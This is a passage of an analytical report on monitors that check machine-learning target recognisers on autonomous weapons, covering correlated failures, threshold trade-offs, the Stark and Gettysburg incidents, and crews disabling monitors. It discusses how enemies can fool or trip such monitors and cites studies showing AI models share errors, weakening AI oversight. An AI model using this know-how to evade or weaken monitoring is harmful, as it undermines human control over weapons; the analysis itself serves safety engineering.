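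Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising from one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of outside experience, and they did not conclude that the method is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. A recogniser that is wrong on 2% of objects fails far more often than that, so its developers can measure m if they collect enough errors.

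### Cases that are hard for both

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why separate development does not produce separate failures. Some cases are harder than others for any component. If one component fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. For two complex components A and B, the chance that both fail is

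pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the average failure rates, and θA and θB are each component's chances of failing on a particular case. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. The table applies this to a recogniser and monitor with the same average rates as before.

| View of the object | Share of objects | Recogniser wrong | Monitor would miss an error | Both |
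|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Poor | 10% | 11% | 55% | 6.05% |
| All objects | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |

Within each row, the recogniser and the monitor fail independently. Overall, u is 0.65% and m is 32.5%. Multiplying the averages would put u at 0.2%, less than a third of its actual value. Developers who report results separately for clear and poor views would see most of this effect.

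### Where a weapon's shared failures come from

The simplest cause of shared failure is a single sensor that feeds both components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, warn that a machine-learning sensor and its guard, their word for a monitor, can fail together if they use similar input data. On a munition, fog or a dirty lens would affect both, as would a fault in the software that cleans up the image before either component receives it. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. That software had no separately designed back-up, and they conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

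Shared training data can be a worse problem than shared weather. Bloomfield and colleagues compare rain with an object missing from the training data. Rain makes several sensors less accurate, but their errors are unlikely to be consistent, so disagreement between them may reveal the problem. If the training data lacks an object, all of the sensors may fail to identify it, with no disagreement to reveal the failure. If a recogniser's library contains many tanks and few tractors, a monitor built from that library has the same gap.

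Many monitors also use the recogniser's internal values. If the network represents a tractor on bare soil almost as it represents a tank, a monitor that measures the distance to stored tank representations will score the tractor as close to them. Confidence scores can fail in the same way, as in the Air Force's account of a recogniser that was confidently wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a confidence score computed as part of the prediction is diverse enough to serve as the only monitor. They suggest adding a check that makes random changes to the features that most affect a label and counts how often the label stays the same, with less trust given to labels that change easily. But they do not recommend this check for detecting unfamiliar surroundings, because a network can give the same wrong label to many similar unfamiliar images.

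Monitoring the network's internal features could still help. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 paper on software that guides aircraft to a runway, points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident output while the network lacks the internal features on which its prediction normally depends. A monitor for those features would reject the prediction. On a weapon, it could catch a "tank" label produced without tank-like features, but it could not catch a tractor that produces those features.

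Components can also share a mistaken assumption made by the people who specified them. On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and both had known faults. The one judged healthier was meant to send the commands, but it could not send anything. A separate device detected the low fuel level and generated a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore such warnings unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

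Littlewood and Rushby trace this failure to a flawed idea of how to judge a computer's health, which affected the requirements for both the control and warning functions. They think the designers probably restricted the warning to avoid false alarms. A weapon would have the same flaw if its monitor could block an attack only after the recogniser had reported a problem. At Dhahran, the assumption that no crew would run a Patriot for so long had a similar effect.

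If the recogniser and its monitor depend on the same image, an enemy's deception can affect both at once. An enemy can look for cases in which both fail and repeat whatever works, so a value of m measured in natural conditions may be much too low in combat. Deceiving both is harder if the monitor depends on something the enemy would have to falsify separately, such as a reading from another kind of sensor.

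### Unfamiliar images and wrong labels

Even a monitor with a perfect view of the scene can leave m high if it looks for the wrong thing. Many monitors flag images that differ from the training data, but the formula depends on whether the recogniser is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the two. With f(x) as the network's label for image x and Ω(x) as the true label, they define the network's scope as

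D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can block a correct label when an unfamiliar image lies inside this scope, and can let an error through when a familiar-looking image lies outside it. The scope has a clear boundary, but unfamiliarity does not. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no step was an obvious place to start calling the images unfamiliar.

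Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a flawless detector of unfamiliar images would miss. They tested two networks on each of 27 mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar photographs. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had different brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes meant to deceive the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. On new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half the tests. On the other two types, it missed more and also flagged many images that the network had labelled correctly.

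The 7% figure will not carry over to a weapon, partly because it depends on the mix of images. Suppose a munition encounters 1,000 familiar vehicles and mislabels 20, and encounters 100 vehicles of types missing from its training and mislabels them all. A perfect detector of unfamiliar vehicles catches the 100 errors and misses the 20, so m is 17%. In a district with the same familiar vehicles but only 20 unfamiliar ones, the same detector misses half of all errors.

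Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The best at detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best at detecting errors, so a buyer who compares monitors on unfamiliar images may choose the wrong one. Dario and colleagues accept the distinction between the two tasks in their work on runway detection, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) evaluates monitors only by whether they reject wrong labels and accept correct ones.

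Developers usually treat all of the recogniser's training images as examples of safe input when they build a monitor, including those the recogniser gets wrong. Leaving those images out can help a little. One network in the study mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Excluding such images raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless flags. The change takes almost no extra work, but the monitor still missed nearly a quarter of the errors.

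### Networks that make the same mistakes

Developers could instead use a second recogniser as the monitor and allow an attack only when both give the same label. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway signalling system around Gothenburg in which two programs each compute the result, and the signals turn red if the results differ. The arrangement fails only when both are wrong in the same way. If the only labels are "target" and "not a target", two recognisers that are both wrong about a tractor will always agree that it is a target, and the monitor will allow the attack.

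The most detailed recent measurements of how often networks are wrong together come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first collection and 60% on the second, at least about double the baseline. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. In the larger comparison, each of these similarities added only about seven or eight percentage points, so choosing a different supplier and design would remove only part of the agreement.

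More accurate models also shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, and question difficulty explained little of it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three commercial models forecast answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier research that puts the typical range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

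Image recognisers may behave differently from language models, particularly if they use different sensors. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while two weapon developers may have quite different image libraries. These studies are still evidence against assuming that two networks fail independently just because different companies built them or because both score well.

### Choosing a monitor that fails differently

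Each of the main remedies removes some shared causes and leaves others.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | What can still fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and place | Strong, because engineers can estimate the effect in advance | Fewer places and hours in which the weapon can attack | Position check and navigation |
| A different physical sensor | Good where the sensors have different weaknesses | Weight, power and money | Recognisers that lack the same vehicle types |
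| A monitor trained on other data | Weak, because separately built networks share many errors | Collecting and labelling more images | Anything that affects the shared sensor |
| A human check | Mixed, because it depends on what the operator knows | Time, staff and a working link | Recogniser and operator, if they have only the same picture |

Littlewood and Rushby give the strongest argument for simple limits. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design faults. They call such a component "possibly perfect".

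Let pA now be the chance that the complex system fails when needed, and pB the chance that the simple system contains any fault. The chance that both fail is then at most pA × pB. The two can be multiplied because a fault in the simple system is present or absent whatever the occasion, so learning that the complex system has failed on a hard case does not make such a fault more likely. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, restates the condition that one system must be simple enough to be possibly perfect.

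Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistaken safety requirement. The bound becomes roughly

C + pA × pB

If the probability of a shared failure, C, is one in 100,000, and the recogniser and monitor fail independently with probabilities pA of one in 1,000 and pB of one in 100, the chance that both fail together is two in 100,000. Improving both systems until pA and pB were one in 10,000 would only halve that total, because C would not change. Beyond a certain point, re-examining the assumptions behind the components is more useful than improving the components further.

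A clock or position check on a weapon could be possibly perfect, but only for the requirement that the weapon not attack outside its permitted time and area. Its effect on u therefore depends on how many of the recogniser's errors happen outside those limits. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a car component designed for use in Germany. If half of the cases outside its intended scope arise because the car is abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. According to the paper, there is no reasonable way to justify a similar figure for advanced detectors of unfamiliar input, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

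If half of the munition's errors would occur outside its permitted area, a location check with the same 99% detection rate would lower u from 2% to 1.01%, slightly better than the 1.2% from the monitor that misses 60% of errors. Using both would give about 0.6%, if the monitor performs equally well inside and outside the area. But Bloomfield and colleagues list GPS among the external systems that can cause common failures. If a munition navigates by satellite and checks its boundary with the same receiver, one fault could cause errors in both. A clock set before launch does not depend on that receiver.

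A second sensor helps most when it works on different physics. Bloomfield and colleagues give the illustrative claim that two object detectors, using different cameras, each find 85% of vehicles and both miss the same vehicle only about 2% of the time. They note that the result depends on weather and time of day, and the 2% figure requires the detectors' misses to be independent. Suppose fog is present a tenth of the time, and each camera misses 60% of vehicles in fog and 10% otherwise. Each still finds 85% on average, but both miss the same vehicle 4.5% of the time. Replacing one camera with a radar that finds 85% regardless of fog would bring the joint rate back to about 2%, provided the radar's and camera's misses had no other common cause. The radar would need its own training from the relevant angles, as Shaya's results show, and a tractor missing from both image libraries could still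 cause both sensors to fail.

A monitor trained on other data can fill gaps in the recogniser's library, but if it is another neural network, it is also hard to verify. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore keep machine learning out of their example guards, since a guard needs a higher level of assurance than the sensor it checks. They are also cautious about using a group of networks, which may add complexity for little benefit. If developers use a second network, they should measure m on the recogniser's actual errors, including errors from conditions that neither training set covers.

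Any added component that can block an attack will sometimes block one needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby count these needless blocks as a separate risk. Their model also assumes that the system reaches a safe state when the monitor trips, but a munition in flight may not have one.

A human check can be more independent than a second network, but it lowers u only if the operator reviews every proposed attack. If the weapon refers an object to its operator only after the monitor trips, the operator never sees the errors that the monitor missed. With u at 1.2%, an operator who reviews every attack and wrongly approves one in ten of those errors would reduce u to 0.12%. An operator who has only the same misleading picture, and approves six in ten, would reduce it to 0.72%.

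## Where to set the threshold between needless inhibition and silent operation

A monitor that trips easily allows less silent operation and prevents more wrong attacks, but it also causes more needless inhibitions, which stop attacks that would have been correct. Detection rates such as 90% give little idea of how many needless inhibitions and cases of silent operation a mission would contain, so it helps to count them.

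### One mission, counted

Suppose a weapon has 1,000 engagement opportunities, meaning objects that its recogniser labels as targets and that it could attack. In 50 of them, the weapon is outside its validated conditions. The monitor trips on 90% of those 50 and, by mistake, on 10% of the other 950. That makes 45 + 95 = 140 inhibitions, 95 of which occur while the weapon is within its validated conditions.

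Suppose also that a fifth of the attacks outside the limits would be wrong and that all those inside would be correct. The 50 attacks outside the limits then include ten errors. The monitor prevents nine of them, and the tenth goes ahead without warning. The other 131 inhibitions stop correct attacks, about 15 for each error prevented.

Of those 131 lost attacks, 36 were outside the limits, so the monitor worked as intended, but the attacks would still have been correct. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would stop 40 correct attacks to prevent the ten errors.

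The example also overstates the monitor's benefit. If the monitor missed 60% of the recogniser's errors, like the one in the earlier fog example, but still tripped on 45 of the 50 cases, it would prevent four errors and stop 136 correct attacks, or 34 for each error prevented. If 1% of the attacks inside the limits were also wrong, there would be about ten more errors, and a monitor that trips at random on a tenth of the attacks inside the limits would prevent about one of them.

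### Changing the base rate and the threshold

The table keeps the monitor the same and changes only the base rate, which is the share of opportunities that fall outside the limits.

| Opportunities outside limits, of 1,000 | Inhibitions | Errors prevented | Correct attacks lost | Lost for each error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 1.8 | 106 | 59 |
| 50 | 140 | 9 | 131 | 15 |
| 200 | 260 | 36 | 224 | 6 |
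| 500 | 500 | 90 | 410 | 4.6 |

The monitor therefore seems least reliable to crews who rarely leave the validated conditions and so need it least. In the first row, 99 of the 108 inhibitions happen inside the limits, and a crew that sees this many false trips may start to ignore or disable the monitor. If a manufacturer tests the monitor on an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar scenes, the results correspond to the last row, which may be far from what a crew in familiar terrain will see.

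Designers can also move the threshold at which the monitor trips. The next table again uses 50 cases outside the limits. Its figures are rounded and based on the assumption that the monitor's scores inside and outside the limits form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Setting | Trips outside limits | Trips inside limits | Errors prevented, of 10 | Correct attacks lost | Extra attacks lost for each extra error prevented |
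|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inhibition | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Loose | 60% | 1% | 6 | 33.5 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 9 | 131 | 32.5 |
| Strict | 98% | 30% | 9.8 | 324 | About 240 |

The last column is the one to use for choosing a setting. The middle setting blocks an average of 15 correct attacks for each error it prevents, but it blocks 32.5 more for each of the three errors it prevents beyond the loose setting. A commander who would give up 20 correct attacks to avoid a wrong one, the ratio in the earlier per-target cost rule, should choose the loose setting. One who would give up 100 should choose the middle setting, and one who would give up 500 should choose the strict one. A commander who would give up fewer than five should not let this monitor block attacks, though it could still warn the crew.

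### A ship under attack and a munition near a village

A warship's gun firing at incoming missiles is close to that last case. A missile that gets through may kill dozens of the crew, while a wrong engagement may kill the one or two people in a friendly aircraft. The commander would be unlikely to give up even one correct engagement to avoid a wrong one. Even a perfect monitor would block four correct engagements for each wrong one it prevented, so the gun should keep working and the monitor should only warn.

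On a day without an attack, the same gun can use the strictest setting without any disadvantage. If an attack comes, the crew has to loosen the setting within the warning time, or the first missile arrives while the gun is still blocked.

An offensive munition searching for vehicles near a village is at the other end, because a missed vehicle usually matters much less than a wrong attack. The share of wrong attacks outside the limits is probably also higher there, because there are more tractors and vans to confuse with targets. If half of those attacks would be wrong instead of a fifth, the middle setting prevents 22.5 errors and loses 117.5 correct attacks, about five for each error prevented. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one then loses 96 correct attacks for each extra error prevented, down from about 240. A commander willing to give up 100 correct attacks to prevent one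 error should now choose the strict setting.

The threshold should also depend on the fallback, because an inhibition does not always lose the attack. Suppose the munition refers all 140 inhibited objects to an operator, who approves four in five of the valid targets and wrongly approves one in ten of the others. At the middle setting and with the original figures, the mission would lose about 26 correct attacks instead of 131 and still avoid eight errors, or about three lost attacks per error avoided. A weapon with a good fallback can therefore have a much stricter threshold than one that can only crash into a field. Buyers who choose the threshold before they know the fallback have to guess how many correct attacks it will lose.

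### A gun left on stand-by: USS *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, which was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. Both missiles hit the ship, killing 37 of its crew. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released its June 1987 investigation report with many passages blacked out.

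According to the Navy's report, the ship's close-in defence gun, a radar-guided Phalanx, was in "stand-by" during the entire attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet about 19 minutes before the first missile hit, without telling the officers of the watch, and was still away. Neither the officer running the watch nor the senior technician on duty switched the gun to its manual air-defence mode. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* states that the crew put the gun on stand-by only about a minute before the first hit, but the Navy's version is more reliable because the Navy questioned everyone involved.

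People, rather than a monitor, had left the gun unable to fire, with the same effect as an inhibition that nobody lifted in time. The released report blacks out the investigators' opinions and so gives no reason for the gun's state, but it does list faults. The gun had intermittently failed one of its operability tests because of a wrongly connected wire, and its calibration was overdue because the crew had not fired it for that purpose since 22 March. Some of the crew wrongly believed that practice firing was allowed only in approved gunnery areas. The captain had not reported the gun as defective because his combat systems officer had told him that it would work with its protective cut-outs overridden.

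The ship also had warning, as the crew tracked the Mirage on radar for 11 minutes. Six minutes before the first hit, a radar operator asked for permission to send the pilot a standard warning, and the watch officer answered, "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed.

The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis attributes the crew's restraint to what they had reason to expect. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraq was almost an ally, and the analysis suggests that briefings may have made crews more afraid of shooting down a friendly aircraft than of being hit. The crew's estimate of the danger was reasonable for any single flight, but 330 flights without an attack on a US warship are statistically compatible with a risk of almost 1% per flight, even if every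 flight posed the same risk. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day, so a 1% risk would soon have led to an attack.

It is uncertain whether the Phalanx would have saved the ship. The investigation concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if its combat system had been properly used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That judgement covers all the ship's weapons and sensors, not only the Phalanx. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that the missiles came in close to the Phalanx's blind zone. The ship would have had to turn to give the gun a clear view, but it held its course until after the second missile hit.

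The destroyer *Coontz* had handled a similar approach three days earlier. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The pilot never turned towards the ship. None of those steps could have killed him and all of them could be undone, so the threshold for getting ready to fire can be far lower than the threshold for firing. The *Stark*'s watch used one threshold for both, and waited for strong evidence of an attack before getting ready.

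### A shootdown with failing aids: USS *Gettysburg*

The opposite error happened in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The American cruiser *Gettysburg* was the air-defence ship for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, and Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier group. The cruiser fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18 jets as they came back to land. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

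Two systems should have shown the cruiser's crew that the jets were friendly. One was identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded query like the one a Patriot crew sent to the British Tornado in 2003. The other was Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on the problems with both. Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and had dropped out repeatedly. The IFF display had several intermittent faults, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes failing to match replies with the tracks that the cruiser shared with other ships. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working.

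The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had a fault. The watch had just changed, and the returning jets appeared to the new operators as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew believed every friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

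Accounts differ on how much the faults mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, too little questioning of decisions on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and mentions neither IFF nor Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although it lists several. The passages The War Zone quotes name the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, but still call the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", given everything he could have known. The faults misled the crew, who could have corrected their mistake by making better use of the remaining information. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system the cruiser shares with many other warships, and that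 the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers.

A missing IFF reply is weak evidence of a missile if the equipment is faulty. Suppose one missile approaches the ship for every ten friendly aircraft, and missiles never reply. If the display shows 99% of friendly replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, from 1:10 to 10:1, which is a probability of 91%. If the display shows only half of friendly replies, a missing reply just doubles the odds, and the probability is 17%. An operator who does not know about the fault will still put the probability at 91%.

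The cruiser's crew needed to know that the aids had failed, and a status monitor could have shown this. The faults lasted for weeks, so blocking the missiles whenever IFF was faulty would have disarmed the group's air-defence ship for much of its time in the area. The ship needed its missiles because Houthi forces had tried to hit Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. A better option is a degraded mode that, while IFF is faulty, displays the fault, stops treating a missing reply as evidence, and prompts the crew to check a second source before classing an object as hostile. That night, a call to the carrier, which was landing the jets, might have been enough if there was time.

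A cease-fire order would have been a last safeguard, but it came late. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first word of an engagement. The shots were about a minute apart.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear command has the same trade-off at much higher stakes. The political scientist Peter Feaver described it in the early 1990s as the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when a legitimate order arrives, even after an enemy has struck first, but never go off by accident or without authority. Most measures that serve one aim weaken the other.

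One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. If only the capital holds the codes, a thief or a rogue officer cannot use the weapon, but an enemy who destroys the capital may leave crews with intact weapons that they cannot fire. Giving the crews the codes avoids this problem, but then the lock no longer restrains them. Feaver called the tighter arrangement assertive control and the looser one delegative control.

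In the mission example, moving the threshold trades needless inhibitions, which are failures of "always", against wrong attacks, which are failures of "never". A better monitor or a better fallback can reduce both, so money spent on those helps more than a long argument about the threshold.

The comparison fails in two places. A nuclear lock checks only whether the code is right, and it seldom blocks a legitimate user who has the code. A monitor of image familiarity has to infer its answer and often gets it wrong, so it gives up much more of "always" for the same gain in "never". Feaver's "never" also concerns weapons that someone uses without authority or that go off by accident. A munition that attacks a tractor is carrying out its commander's order but hitting the wrong object, which codes would not prevent.

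Nuclear weapons also spend decades unused, so the requirement that they "never" go off without authorization applies every day, while the requirement that they "always" work when ordered applies perhaps once. A ship's gun on a quiet patrol is similar. The crew of the *Stark* spent months in that position before the one evening when the ship's defenses had to work.

### When an enemy trips the monitor

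The base rate in these examples depends on weather and terrain, but an enemy who knows the monitor's limits can also change it through what Scharre calls behavioral hacking. If the enemy raised the share of opportunities outside the limits from 5% to 50%, the same monitor, working as designed, would block 500 opportunities in 1,000 instead of 140.

An enemy can begin an attack by triggering a block that stops a defensive gun from firing. Designers therefore have good reason to require the crew's consent before any single signal that an enemy can influence blocks the gun.

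The easiest response is to keep the limits secret, which works until the enemy has seen enough attacks fail to work them out or has captured an intact munition. The weapon's own crews, their commanders and the lawyers who review it still need to know the real limits, because the *Gettysburg* incident shows the danger of operators not knowing the condition of their own equipment.

Varying the limits between munitions makes them harder for an enemy to learn. If half of a batch used the loose setting and half the middle one, a trick that stopped some munitions would not stop all of them. But the mix performs worse than a single setting when no enemy interferes. In the mission example, it would on average prevent 7.5 errors and lose 82 correct attacks. A single setting between the two, which trips on 79% of cases outside the limits and 4% of cases inside them, would prevent 7.9 errors and lose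 about 70 correct attacks. Designers also have to vary the limits only towards more caution than the tests support, because a looser limit would let some munitions attack in untested conditions.

Referring inhibited cases to an operator removes most of the enemy's gain if the operator has another view of the scene and can answer in time. The operator can also learn from the pattern of requests. If ten munitions report fog over a valley where the weather service reports clear skies, the commander has reason to suspect deception and should not loosen the threshold remotely until someone has looked.

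### Who chooses, and when

Designers and testers have data on how often the monitor trips at each setting, but they do not know where the weapon will fight or how much a missed target will matter. They are best placed to list the settings with the drawbacks of each, and to offer a few tested ones. They can also fix limits that nobody in the field can loosen, such as a ban on attacking undesignated targets outside the validated conditions. A single factory threshold for all missions would be too strict for a ship under attack or too loose for a munition near a village.

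The commander who plans the mission should choose among the tested settings before launch, for a stated place and period, because that commander knows the area, the threat and whether civilians are present, and answers for both needless inhibition and silent operation. A munition without a data link cannot receive a new setting after launch, so the commander's choice should allow for conditions getting worse on the way.

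A ship's commander also has to decide in advance what will change the setting. The captain of the *Stark* told the watch officer to keep a close eye on the aircraft but did not order a higher state of readiness. He believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the watch officers did. The rules of engagement allowed him to defend the ship and stated that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack. But authority to act early is different from an expectation that officers will use it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis. A written trigger, such as "gun to manual mode when an aircraft on an attack profile comes within 40 miles", would have left less to the watch officers' judgment.

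Crews know things that nobody could have known earlier, above all the current state of their sensors. They also have the least time to decide, and the crew of a defensive gun bears all the harm from holding fire and little of the harm from a wrong shot. Crews should be free to make the threshold stricter whenever they like. Loosening it is harder to justify unless they are protecting themselves or others from an attack in progress, and even then it should last for a limited time that the system records. For an offensive weapon, someone who would be in no danger if the weapon held fire should decide whether to loosen it.

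Knowledge of any of these choices can be lost at a change of watch. The *Gettysburg*'s new operators inherited faulty equipment without knowing it, and the *Stark*'s officers disagreed about their own ship's readiness. A display that always shows the current setting, who chose it and which aids have failed would cost little. Crews also need to understand why the setting was chosen, or they may change it the first time it needlessly inhibits the weapon.

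## Why crews override or disable inhibitions

In the mission example, 131 of the 140 inhibitions stopped an attack that would have been correct, so nearly every inhibition looks like a fault to the crew. The nine that prevented an error look the same, because the weapon holds fire, the object drives away, and nobody learns that it was a tractor. If the nine fall at random among the 140, there is about an even chance that none of a crew's first ten inhibitions is useful, and about a one-in-four chance that none of its first twenty is. A crew could therefore decide in good faith that the monitor is broken. Commanders could counter this by having someone review the recorded pictures after each mission and tell the crew which inhibitions prevented a wrong attack.

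### What false alarms do to trust

Psychologists use the term cry-wolf effect for people's tendency to ignore an alarm that has often been wrong. Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the standard early work on it. *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley's review of research on how people use automated aids, describes two ways in which trust goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as Patriot crews did in 2003, and disuse is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. The review adds that false alarms often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

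*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment on how the two kinds of error affect people differently. Compliance is what a person does when an aid raises an alert, and reliance is what the person does when it is silent. Thirty-two students steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when its value left a stated range. This happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, and three had a voice alert, each with a different error pattern. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

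| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Skill at telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40, all correct | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 72, of which 32 were false | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8, all correct, with 32 failures missed | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, but only the one that gave false alarms made students clearly worse on the gauge than having no aid. Students with that aid still agreed with 93% of its correct alerts, and they accepted 35% of the false ones. They took about four times as long to agree with correct alerts as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge each time. They also steered worse in the seconds before any alert, so false alarms had reduced their reliance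 on the aid as well as their compliance. Misses did not measurably change how quickly students responded to alerts.

Each group had only eight students, and the researchers dropped one student's results because they were so poor. The task also weighted missed failures and false reports equally, so the result does not show that needless inhibitions are worse than silent operation on a weapon. It does suggest that weapon crews would lose trust quickly, since about 94% of inhibitions in the mission example were false, compared with fewer than half of the alerts in the study's worst condition.

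Cafarelli and Hansman (1998), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, found a similar reaction in a more realistic test. US Air Force F-16 pilots flew a simulator with a missile warning sensor that had two levels of automation, at three false-alarm rates. As the rate rose, pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation, reacted more slowly to alerts, and took more missile hits. Even pilots who expressed little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to switching the sensor off, which Cafarelli and Hansman attribute to the difficulty and danger of the task. The sensor protected the pilots themselves, and crews have less reason to tolerate a monitor that mainly protects people on the ground.

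Evidence from real alarms is more mixed. Investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some mid-air collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft on converging paths. Although 45% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens, so they can check an alert at a glance. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), also on air traffic control, still warns that frequent false alerts can lead to disuse, particularly when they sound the same as other alarms.

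People may also keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Crews therefore do not reliably match their trust to a monitor's performance, and a manufacturer cannot assume that they will switch off only the unreliable ones.

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* describes research on how pilots' trust in one component affects their trust in the whole system. Experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which limits the effect. On a munition with several monitors, an oversensitive check for unfamiliar scenes might lead crews to distrust a sound position check as well. A display that names the monitor behind each inhibition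 would help crews distrust only the unreliable one.

### Incentives above the crew

A crew under fire has the simplest motive to override an inhibition, because it may die if its gun does not shoot. The crew of an offensive munition risks much less, but it may have waited hours for a target, and a vehicle it lets go may attack the crew's own side the next day.

Commanders' reports show destroyed vehicles and munitions that returned unused or crashed in a field, but errors that a monitor prevented do not appear anywhere. A commander whose superiors judge results by the number of vehicles destroyed therefore has a reason to tolerate overrides, at least until a wrong attack becomes public.

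Before a sale, a manufacturer has reason to make the monitor sensitive, because it fears blame for an accident. After the sale, it has reason to weaken the monitor, because customers complain about a weapon that declines 140 of 1,000 opportunities, and a rival product with no monitor may look more reliable in a demonstration. The manufacturer can respond by loosening the threshold in a software update or adding a switch that turns the monitor off. Buyers can reduce this pressure by counting wrong attacks as well as missed opportunities in trials.

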